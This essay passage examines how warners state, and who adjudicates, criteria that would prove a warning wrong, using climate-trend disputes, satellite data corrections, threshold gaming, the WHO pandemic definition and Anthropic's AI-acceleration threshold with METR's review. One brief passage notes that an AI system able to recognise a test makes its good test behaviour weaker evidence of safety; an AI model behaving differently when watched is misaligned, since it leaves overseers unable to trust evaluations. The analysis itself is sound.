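Jeff Knight and eight colleagues had come much closer to naming a criterion in a short piece titled "Do global temperature trends over the last decade falsify climate predictions?" It appeared in Thorne's (2009) *Global Climate*, a chapter of the annual State of the Climate report led by the US agency NOAA. The surface had warmed by only 0.07°C in the decade to 2008, while climate scientists expected about 0.2°C per decade.

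Knight and colleagues examined ten simulations from one climate model, all with long-term warming close to the expected rate. The simulations often had flat periods of a decade or less, but they ruled out, at the 95% level, a flat trend of 15 years or more. Knight and colleagues concluded that an absence of warming this long was needed "to create a discrepancy with the expected present-day warming rate."

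That is nearly a disconfirmation criterion, but it depends on a single model and applies only to surface temperatures, not to the troposphere. Researchers must also subtract the effect of El Niño and La Niña before applying it. Meeting the criterion would have cast doubt on the expected rate of warming, not on whether greenhouse gases warm the planet.

In 2009 the last condition made the criterion easier to meet, so it did not work as an escape clause. Subtracting the effects of El Niño and La Niña lowered the decade's temperature trend from 0.07°C to zero. Knight and colleagues published that result anyway, and predicted that warming would resume within a few years.

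Monckton's 17 years of satellite data did not meet this criterion, because they came from the troposphere and still included the El Niño. The surface data did not meet it either. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf subtracted the effects of volcanoes and the sun as well as El Niño, and calculated warming of 0.14 to 0.20°C per decade between 1995 and 2010, depending on the record.

### Choosing the record

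dana1981 (2012), in *Global Surface Warming Since 1995*, compared several records over almost the same period. The author writes for Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, and was answering someone who had applied Santer's 17 years to surface temperatures. A trend is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance without any underlying warming.

| Record | What it covers | Trend from February 1995 (°C per decade) | Significant? |
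|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Surface | 0.13 ± 0.12 | Yes |
| NOAA | Surface | 0.095 ± 0.12 | No |
| University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) | Lower troposphere | 0.12 ± 0.21 | No |
| RSS | Lower troposphere | 0.048 ± 0.21 | No |

All four trends were positive, yet a critic could truthfully say that three of them showed "no statistically significant warming", which sounds like "no warming". The UAH trend is compatible with no warming and also with warming at 0.3°C per decade, so it is too uncertain to refute either side.

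The results were clearer in surface records, and over more years. In *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged "hiatus" in global warming*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2015) tested trends ending in each year from 1984 to 2014 and found significant warming whenever they included at least 17 years of data. They report the same result with other surface records and statistical methods, although dana1981 had found that NOAA's trend fell just short of significance over one period of at least 17 years.

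Shorter periods were much less reliable. The 14-year trend was not statistically significant in ten of those years, and the 13-year trend was not significant in thirteen. By that standard, the climate had "paused" for a third or more of a period in which it warmed by 0.6°C. Lewandowsky and colleagues also found that scientists writing about the pause dated its start anywhere from 1993 to 2003.

Lewandowsky and others tested whether warming had stopped, not whether it had slowed. Several climate scientists, including Santer, thought this group had gone too far in denying that anything unusual had happened, and published a reply on the "warming slowdown", which a 2016 post on Judith Curry's blog describes. Ed Hawkins, who co-wrote the reply, stressed that climate scientists agreed that warming had not stopped.

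### The satellite record changes

In December 2015 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing at which he and several witnesses argued that satellite data had falsified the climate models. Santer and Mears (2016), in *A Response to the "Data or Dogma?" hearing*, pointed out that satellites infer air temperature from microwaves emitted by oxygen, and that researchers have to make large corrections before they can calculate a trend. From 1979 to 2014 every record for the middle troposphere showed warming, but from 1996 to 2014 whether the records showed warming or cooling depended on how researchers made the corrections.

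One correction accounts for drift in a satellite's orbit. A satellite that once passed overhead at 7:30 p.m. may years later pass at 4:30 p.m., when the air is warmer. RSS had used a climate model to subtract this false warming. In March 2016, it announced that it had been subtracting too much from one satellite, NOAA-15, and published a new record for the middle troposphere that showed more warming (RSS 2016).

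Roy Spencer and John Christy, prominent sceptics who produce the rival UAH record, objected the same day. Spencer (2016), in *Comments on New RSS v4 Pause-Busting Global Temperature Dataset*, blamed an older satellite, NOAA-14. While it and NOAA-15 were both flying, its readings had warmed by 0.20°C per decade relative to NOAA-15's, and RSS had kept both without deciding which was wrong. Spencer thought this explained perhaps two-thirds of the change. He added that weather balloons and UAH both showed a rise of 0.16°C between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, while RSS now showed 0.28°C.

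RSS replied that NOAA-14 could not explain most of the difference between its old and new records, because both treated the satellite the same way apart from the time-of-day correction. In case Spencer was right that the satellite was faulty, RSS also calculated the trend with NOAA-14 left out as far as possible. This lowered the trend from 0.133 to 0.114°C per decade, still higher than in the old record. Leaving out NOAA-15 instead raised it by 0.010°C per decade. Spencer had also conceded, in a note added to his post, that the time-of-day correction might account for most of the change between the two RSS records.

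In 2017, RSS made the same kind of correction to its lower-troposphere record, which Monckton had used. *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset* (Mears and Wentz, 2017) raised the trend since 1979 from 0.134 to 0.174°C per decade, an increase larger than the margin of error of about 0.03 that Mears had quoted in 2014. *Major correction to satellite data shows 140% faster warming since 1998* (Hausfather, 2017) reports that since 1998 the new record shows warming 2.4 times as fast as the old one.

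The suspicion that RSS changed its correction to remove an embarrassing result seems mostly unfounded. Satellites flying at the same time had disagreed in a way that the old correction couldn't explain, so RSS had a reason to fix it whatever the effect on the trend. Sceptics who knew the data well had also publicly doubted the RSS record two years before Monckton relied on it. Spencer wrote in 2011 that Christy was "pretty convinced" that it contained false cooling from NOAA-15.

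The new record has not settled the matter. Hausfather reports that different reasonable corrections for the time of day gave trends from 0.13 to 0.22°C per decade, and that UAH's latest revision had reduced the warming in its record. RSS's *FAQ about the V4.0 TLT Update* (2017) found that balloon data from about 1998 to 2007 agreed better with RSS than with UAH, the opposite of what Spencer had found for the middle troposphere. Anyone who had said that "17 years without warming in the satellite data" would prove their warning wrong would also have had to specify the dataset and version.

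### Staying just under a limit

Monckton could change only what people said about the temperature, but a company or an official can often change the measured quantity itself. If a rule imposes a burden on everyone above a published limit, those who would be slightly above it gain a lot by moving slightly below. But the danger usually rises gradually, so a small move hardly reduces it.

American banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, because large sums in cash can be a sign of crime. In 2015 federal prosecutors charged Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, with evading this rule. According to the indictment, he had withdrawn $50,000 at a time until bank staff asked him about it. He then made at least 106 withdrawals of less than $10,000, totaling $952,000. Hastert pleaded guilty. An investigator who looked only at the banks' reports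 would have thought the large withdrawals had stopped.

The limit was still of some use. Splitting up transactions to avoid a report is itself a crime in the United States, and a long series of withdrawals just below $10,000 is suspicious. Officials can often detect this sort of gaming if they also collect data on activity below the limit.

If a warner said "I will worry less if nobody trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations", a company could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and have a model that was almost as capable. But a model below the limit doesn't prove that its developer was avoiding the limit, since better algorithms also reduce the compute a model needs. A cluster of models just under the limit, with hardly any just over it, would be better evidence of deliberate avoidance.

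Staying just under a limit is a problem when the limit applies to something that merely tends to accompany the danger, such as cash or computing power. It is harmless when the limit applies to the danger itself. If a river is safe to drink from below a certain concentration of lead, a factory that keeps the river slightly below that level has achieved the rule's purpose.

### Why warning indicators are secret

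Intelligence services that watch for an attack keep lists of warning signs, called indicators, such as cancelled military leave or unusual movements of fuel. They keep the lists secret because an enemy who knew the signs could hide them, or produce them so often without attacking that the watchers stopped paying attention.

India's nuclear tests show how disclosing evidence can help the other side hide what it is doing. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador showed Indian officials some of the evidence, and India held off. In May 1998 it carried out five tests at the same site, and American intelligence gave no warning. Indian engineers had done much of the work at night and had put equipment back in its usual place before the satellites could photograph it.

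The disclosure also helped to delay India's tests by more than two years. Concealment only partly explains why the tests later came as a surprise. An official review led by Admiral David Jeremiah also blamed American analysts for assuming that India's new government would think as they did.

Hiding a sign makes its absence much less informative. Suppose an intelligence service puts the chance of an attack at 0.20, and a certain sign appears before 80% of attacks and 10% of the time otherwise. If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate should fall to about 0.05. But if the attacker knows about the sign and hides it well enough that it appears before only 20% of attacks, its absence should lower the estimate only to 0.18. A service that didn't know the attacker had learned about the sign would still lower its estimate to 0.05, which is far too low. Similarly, good behaviour in a test is weaker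 evidence that an AI system is safe if the system can recognise the test.

Keeping a list of criteria secret also prevents outsiders from correcting it. In the early 1980s the Soviet KGB ran a secret programme called RYAN to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later revealed that one of the signs was a rise in the price paid to blood donors. Blood donors in Britain are not paid, as almost anyone there could have pointed out.

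An intelligence service can keep its criteria secret because it mainly has to convince its own government, but a public warner has to convince strangers. They have no reason to give the warner credit for a criterion they can't see, unless the warner seals a written copy and opens it later.

### Which hazards leave room for gaming?

Nobody can easily move an asteroid to make a warning look wrong, and the same is nearly true of changing the global temperature. An opponent can choose which dates and temperature record to cite, but can't cool the planet for 17 years. Fear that someone will stage or hide the evidence is therefore a poor reason for an astronomer or a climate scientist to withhold a criterion about these measurements, though they do have reason to worry about being misquoted.

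An epidemic is an intermediate case. The virus can't manipulate the case count, but a government that fears for its trade and tourism may test less or report fewer cases. A criterion based on official case numbers is therefore much easier to manipulate than one based on virus levels in sewage that several laboratories sample independently.

The people who build weapons or AI often control much of the evidence about the dangers, and they may profit if others think the technology is safe. Warners in these fields therefore have the strongest case for keeping some details to themselves, but that case has to be made for each sign separately. A company can easily influence a figure it calculates and reports about itself, but it has much less control over a public accident or a result that outsiders can reproduce. A warner who refuses to name a criterion for fear of gaming should be able to say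 who would game it and how.

Refusing to state a criterion does not protect anyone from misquotation either. Critics attributed one to Santer that he had not stated, as they had with Sagan. Knight and colleagues could at least point to a published list of conditions.

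## Who decides whether a criterion has been met?

Knight and his colleagues published their conditions for doubting the expected rate of warming, but they didn't name anyone to decide whether temperatures had met those conditions. Bloggers, a senator and two rival satellite teams all made that judgment themselves. Even a public and honestly meant criterion can fail to settle a dispute if the two sides don't accept the same adjudicator, meaning whoever has the authority to declare that the criterion has been met.

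### What a verdict is worth

Most people can't check for themselves whether a criterion has been met, so they rely on someone else's verdict. How much that verdict should change their beliefs depends on who gives it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's AI system has passed a safety test, and that a neutral judge would announce a pass 90% of the time if the system had passed and 10% of the time if it hadn't. An announced pass from this judge has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the listener's estimate from 50% to 90%.

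Now suppose the company judges itself, and would announce a pass 95% of the time if the system had passed and 60% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio is only about 1.6, so an announced pass raises belief that the system passed to just 0.61. The company's verdict is still informative when it goes against the company's own interest. If the company admits that the system failed, belief falls to 0.11, close to the 0.10 it would reach if the neutral judge reported a failure.

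A verdict can also push two people apart, even when both follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a critic and a warner both start at 0.50, but the critic thinks the judge is neutral and the warner thinks the judge is biased. The same announcement then moves the critic to 0.90 and the warner to only 0.61.

### Polyoma virus in bacteria

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources and usually copied inside bacteria. They had no evidence of harm, but they worried that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might carry foreign genes, such as those of a tumour virus, out of the laboratory and into people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules in 1976.

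Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH, with Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and others, then tested the fear directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents but isn't known to harm people. It infects mice so easily that if bacteria passed on even a small dose of working virus, the mice should develop antibodies in their blood. The team put polyoma DNA into weakened laboratory *E. coli* in a high-containment building at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

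Polyoma's DNA is a closed loop, and the researchers had to cut the loop open before inserting it, so a single inserted copy is broken. Two copies placed end to end contain an unbroken sequence across the join, and a cell can rebuild the loop from that sequence. The team therefore tried both single and double copies.

In two papers in *Science* in March 1979, the team reported that mice did not catch polyoma from eating the live bacteria or being injected with them. Mice did become infected when the team injected them with a bacterial virus, lambda phage, that carried the double copy. A third paper that September reported that purified recombinant DNA could cause tumours in young hamsters, while the live bacteria did not.

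The team found these results reassuring. Even the preparations that infected mice were far less infectious than polyoma itself, so moving the virus's DNA into bacteria seemed to make it safer to handle. In December of that year, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature*, in an article whose title asked whether recent experiments had "assessed all the risks". They gave more weight to the positive results, in which some of the recombinant material had infected animals or given them tumours.

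Both sides accepted the measurements but seem to have differed mainly over what to compare them with. Bacteria carrying polyoma genes are a small danger compared with polyoma virus, but ordinary *E. coli* can't give a mouse polyoma at all, so any infection by way of bacterial material is a new danger by that comparison. Nobody had settled beforehand which comparison would count, or whether an injection of phage was a fair model of an accident. The test also covered only one virus in one weakened strain, so people could still argue about every other combination.

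I think the team had the stronger argument about the strain they tested, because people feared that the live bacteria would escape.

 The critics had the better of it about how far the result reached.

No one outside the NIH had the standing to decide between them. The NIH paid for much of the country's recombinant DNA research, wrote the safety rules and employed the scientists who ran the test. It had relaxed the rules in December 1978, before any of the three papers came out. Some of the scientists who signed the 1974 letter had changed their minds by 1977, after specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened strain could not become an epidemic germ. The polyoma results therefore supported a relaxation already well under way, and it is hard to say what result would have reversed it.

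When Joseph Califano, the health secretary who had commissioned the study of the swine flu programme, approved the looser rules, he tried to improve how the evidence was judged. He enlarged the NIH's advisory committee and brought in members from outside molecular biology, including some critics. They could question the evidence, though they remained a minority. Decades of work with the weakened strain have since produced no known epidemic. That is much better evidence for the NIH's conclusion than the mouse experiments were, but it was not available in 1979.

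### Did "pandemic" mean deadly?

The WHO had more authority over influenza than the NIH had over recombinant DNA, but it still ended up in a dispute over what its own criterion was. In April 2009 a new strain of swine flu appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, the WHO declared a pandemic. Its planning guidance required community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. The guidance did not require the disease to be severe, and Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, called this pandemic moderate.

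But until early May, a page on the WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO removed the phrase after a CNN reporter asked about it. When most patients turned out to have a mild illness, critics in the Council of Europe and elsewhere accused the WHO of having loosened its definition so that it could declare a pandemic.

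The accusation was more plausible because some of those involved had financial interests. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some experts who had helped write earlier WHO guidance had taken payments from companies that made influenza drugs or vaccines. The WHO also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret until August 2010, saying it wanted to protect them from pressure.

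It makes sense to leave severity out of the criterion, because officials can see a virus spreading between countries within weeks, while early death rates are unreliable. Hospitals record deaths long before anyone counts the people who had mild cases and stayed at home. Even the final toll depends on the method. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 virus, while researchers later estimated between about 150,000 and 575,000 in its first year. If the criterion had required "enormous numbers" of deaths, somebody would have had to choose between those figures and decide what counts as enormous.

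The critics still had a point about how the public understood the word "pandemic". Many governments had planned for something like 1918, so the word set off plans made for a severe disease, and the WHO's own website had encouraged people to think it meant one.

The WHO asked a committee of outside experts to review its conduct, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme three decades earlier. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on the decision. It also criticised the WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, changing its web pages without explanation, keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret and having no consistent way to measure severity.

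That year, the researcher Peter Doshi argued in the WHO's own *Bulletin* that both sides of the dispute over the definition were mistaken about what had changed. The WHO had never had a formal definition of pandemic influenza to alter. It had published various descriptions, and had declared the pandemic under a separate set of rules about phases, which were fairly precise but which most people had never read.

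### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has a criterion that is met when AI has doubled the speed of AI progress. Meeting it is a reason for more concern, whereas meeting a disconfirmation criterion is a reason for less, but in both cases someone has to judge whether the criterion has been met. A sceptic who promised to start worrying at that doubling would depend on the same judgment as Anthropic.

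Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. For this second condition, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

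The company had already had to fix the wording once. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when the company meant doubling the rate at which capabilities improve.

The two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra (2026) gives a rough model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, in which progress depends on both researchers and computing power. Doubling overall progress would therefore require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. Because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, their work would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by late 2026 is about ten times, since the easier discoveries have already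 been made. On the productivity reading, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold much earlier.

Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", an employee, the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. An outside review becomes compulsory only if Anthropic itself has concluded that a model is over the threshold and the risk report covering that model is heavily redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review sooner, and Anthropic has invited reviews that the policy did not require.

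METR was one of those invited reviewers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions were too coarse. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describe how the verdicts changed between August and November.

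| When | Who | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August, public risk report | Anthropic | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | Anthropic | Best estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| 5 November | METR, with private data | Plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against |
| 6 November | Cotra, from public documents | Already crossed |
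| 9 November | Anthropic, on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a filing for its stock market listing | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Some of these verdicts are compatible because they concern different dates or different things. A single model can fall short while the company expects its research as a whole to go twice as fast. But METR objected to the gap between the first two rows. It calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and thought the public version had understated the speed-up. "Less than 2" was true of that figure but gave readers the wrong impression of how close it was to 2.

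### Evidence that readers could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

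People who accept METR's central figures could still disagree about whether the threshold has been met. If progress has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, then without AI it would now be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. Progress would be double the old rate but only about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) what Anthropic would expect today without AI's help, which falls short of the threshold. The policy mentions both comparisons, which favours the stricter reading. But it also has a separate condition that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling, which would add little if the comparison had already removed every other cause. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities in general.

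Outsiders can't settle this by checking the data, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive would make sense for a firm that thinks faster AI progress is dangerous, and also for one that wants to keep its lead. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

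Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a person who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The hidden scores from unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, but its members would then need someone to interpret it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

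Declaring the threshold met on the basis of an expected speed-up made the decision even harder for the public to check. There is a strong case for allowing this, because benchmarks reveal a speed-up only after the research behind it has happened, and a rule that waited for observed results could come too late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had recognised a past speed-up only afterwards. But outsiders can at least examine an observed speed-up, whereas an expected one depends on the company's forecasts, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Zinner adds that the filing does not identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or the date.

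It is also unclear whether Anthropic ruled against its own interest. Meeting the threshold brings unwelcome duties, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. But the announcement came in a document for prospective investors. Some of them would be glad to hear that the company's research was speeding up, and a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. The admission therefore deserves more weight than a company's claim to be safe, but less than it would if it had only drawbacks for the company.

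### Who would certify a scientific consensus?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The ban would stay until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably.

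The statement specifies what would end the demand for a ban, which many people who warn of catastrophe don't do. But it doesn't specify who would certify the scientific consensus, which scientists count, or how many may dissent. The people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that would build superintelligence. Including them would give interested parties a vote, but much of the expertise would be lost without them. Hinton, Bengio and other signatories also belong to the scientific community whose consensus is required, so they could prevent it by remaining unconvinced.

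Governments have solved a similar problem for climate change by setting up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its authors assess published research, and its member governments approve the summaries line by line. This works partly because most of the evidence is public. A panel on superintelligence would have to judge the safety of something nobody had yet built, using data that companies may refuse to publish.

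### Judges whom both sides accepted

The three centres that tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 were easy to accept as judges. The warning network had set its threshold before anyone had seen the object, other astronomers could repeat the calculations, and none of the centres stood to gain from a particular answer. Their highest estimates of the impact risk also differed slightly, which showed that they were not copying one another.

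The WHO appointed Fineberg's committee, which had to judge motives as well as numbers. But Fineberg had already criticised health officials over the 1976 swine flu programme, so the WHO's critics could not easily claim that he always sided with officials. The committee also published findings that embarrassed the WHO. METR has earned some trust in a similar way. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and it has repeatedly criticised the company's evidence, including in its October review of misalignment risk. But it sees only what Anthropic shows it and can publish only what Anthropic allows.

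Choosing a judge before the result is known helps too, though it doesn't guarantee that the loser will accept the verdict. In 2010 Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley who doubted some of the work behind existing temperature records, started a project to recalculate them. Some of the money came from a foundation linked to Charles Koch, whose foundations had also funded critics of climate policy. Anthony Watts, a blogger who argued that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated global warming, wrote in March 2011 that he would accept the project's findings even if they proved him wrong. That October, Muller's team reported that the land had warmed about as much as the earlier records showed. Watts rejected the result, objecting that the team had analysed the wrong period and announced its findings before peer review.

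Muller publicly changed his mind. Watts did not, but he had said in advance whose judgment he would accept, so anyone could compare his October objections with his March promise.

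## What does it cost to warn without saying what would prove the warning wrong?

Watts made a promise his readers could hold him to. A warner who never makes such a promise avoids that embarrassment, but may lose people's trust anyway. People can stop believing a warner whose earlier warnings came to nothing, like the boy who cried wolf. They can also discount a warning because they can't check it, even if the warner has never been wrong.

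Naming a date in a warning risks a false alarm, but leaving it out gives people nothing to check. Critics often treat these as one problem, though wording that avoids one exposes the warner to the other. Researchers have measured the damage from false alarms many times, mostly with weather warnings. Damage from uncheckable warnings is much harder to find in their results.

### False alarms on icy roads

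LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a computerised decision aid. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing.

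In an experiment with 354 students, those who saw many more false alarms followed the weather advice less, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry wolf effect in decisions about weather. The effect was moderate, and slightly reducing the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more.

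Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving it untreated when it freezes costs $6,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. Over 100 nights with a 20% chance, salting every night costs $100,000, and never salting costs about $120,000. The advice to salt is sound on all 100 nights, but the temperature stays above freezing on about 80 of them. Someone who hears only "salt tonight" will think the advice is usually wrong, but if they also hear "20%", they can see that the forecasts are accurate.

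The worse a disaster is compared with the cost of preventing it, the more false alarms a sensible warner will give. If precautions would prevent a disaster that would do 50 times as much harm as they cost, they are worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster is above 2%. Nearly all warnings given at about that probability will be false alarms.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which players used forecasts to decide whether to sound a siren. Probabilities persuaded more players to sound it than flat recommendations did, because the false certainty of a recommendation made it more vulnerable to the cry wolf effect. Forecasts that gave both worked nearly as well as could be hoped from the combination. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the level of risk led to the recommendation could replace giving the probability. A warner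 who explains their reasoning at length but declines to give a probability may therefore get less protection from the explanation than they expect.

### Do false alarms cost lives?

The evidence from real storms is less consistent. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%.

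The effects are large, but the study compares places statistically, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. It also doesn't show how false alarms would change what people do. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that they overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings. Their impressions of the false alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio in their county. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter.

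Stranger still, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, and so were people who thought warnings were more accurate. Perhaps residents and forecasters mean different things by "false alarm". A person who hears that a tornado touched down ten miles away may feel that the warning was right, even though their own house was never in danger. Other survey research found that people define the term in widely varying ways and, unlike Lim and colleagues, that a county's actual false alarm ratio predicts how people respond.

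False alarms probably do some harm, but less reliably than warners fear. Missing a disaster can be worse for a warner's reputation. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière with the failures to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan. People later judged the evacuation justified even though the feared eruption never came, while the failures to warn brought lasting criticism. The paper also argues that people stop complying with alerts soonest when they hear each one as a yes-or-no prediction.

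It is unclear how far this applies to warnings of a global catastrophe. Oklahomans may hear several tornado warnings in one spring and learn within an hour whether each was right. People may wait decades to learn whether a warning about AI or the climate was right, and they have no long series of similar warnings from the same person to judge by.

### Forty-eight expired forecasts

The climate debate has a long series of warnings, though from many different people. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected forecasts of climate-related catastrophe in *Apocalypse now?*. They found 79, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary of their research. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. Fischbeck was also troubled that so many of the forecasts gave dates with no mention of uncertainty.

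How much a perfect record of failure discredits forecasters depends on how likely they said the disasters were. If 48 people each give an independent disaster a 2% chance, there is a 38% chance that none of the disasters happens. If they each say 10%, that chance falls to 0.6%. If they each say disaster is certain, a single failure is enough to refute them. Real forecasts of climate disaster are not independent, since many rely on the same assumptions. But anyone who named a date without a probability can't later claim to have meant 2%.

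Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when the forecast fails. This is strictly true of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the forecast was right. It is a weaker excuse for forecasts of famine or flooded cities, because those disasters would leave plenty of witnesses.

They also found that forecasts that include uncertainty have a smaller presence online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other people do. So the public probably hears more from confident amateurs than from cautious experts. If people lose trust when a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, they may also lose trust in scientists who never gave that date.

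However, the collection can't show how much trust anyone lost, because Rode and Fischbeck studied the forecasts and how visible they were, not what listeners thought afterwards. They advise climate scientists to make smaller, short-term predictions regularly, with expert estimates of the uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate the forecasters are.

### Does admitting uncertainty protect trust?

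People who warn of catastrophe and admit they might be wrong could lose trust immediately but keep more of it if the evidence changes. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in five survey experiments about COVID-19, with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty of scientists' projections reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying it could raise support for their advice at first, but when the projections were later reversed, that gain shrank and trust in science could fall.

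Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, looked more closely at the reversal. They had 800 people read a statement from an imaginary health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. The statement had four versions, which Undark describes in *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). In one, the authority expressed no doubt. In another, it said the finding was uncertain but didn't explain why. The other two gave a reason for the uncertainty, either that few people had received the vaccine yet or that patients' outcomes were hard to track. Participants then read new evidence that the statement was wrong.

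People lost less trust in the authority if it had admitted uncertainty beforehand, and explaining the uncertainty did not seem to reduce their trust. In a British experiment, also about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine announcement, people who had read the more confident version lost more trust.

Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little harm to trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared statements with and without expressions of uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the 28 studies individually found no effect.

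An average effect of zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out, though. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) started from the idea that people want evidence for their own view to sound certain. If so, a hedge would reduce trust among those who already agree with the evidence. When someone who warns of catastrophe adds a caveat, the people most likely to lose trust may therefore be their own supporters, who are also the people they hear from most.

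### The cost of being uncheckable

None of these experiments varied whether a warner said what would prove the warning wrong, which is different from saying that a finding is uncertain. The health authority in the 2024 experiment could have promised to withdraw its statement if more than a certain number of patients developed inflammation, but no version did. The closest evidence is Ebersole and colleagues' finding that people thought less of a scientist who never checked a result, but that concerns checking a result rather than saying what would overturn it.

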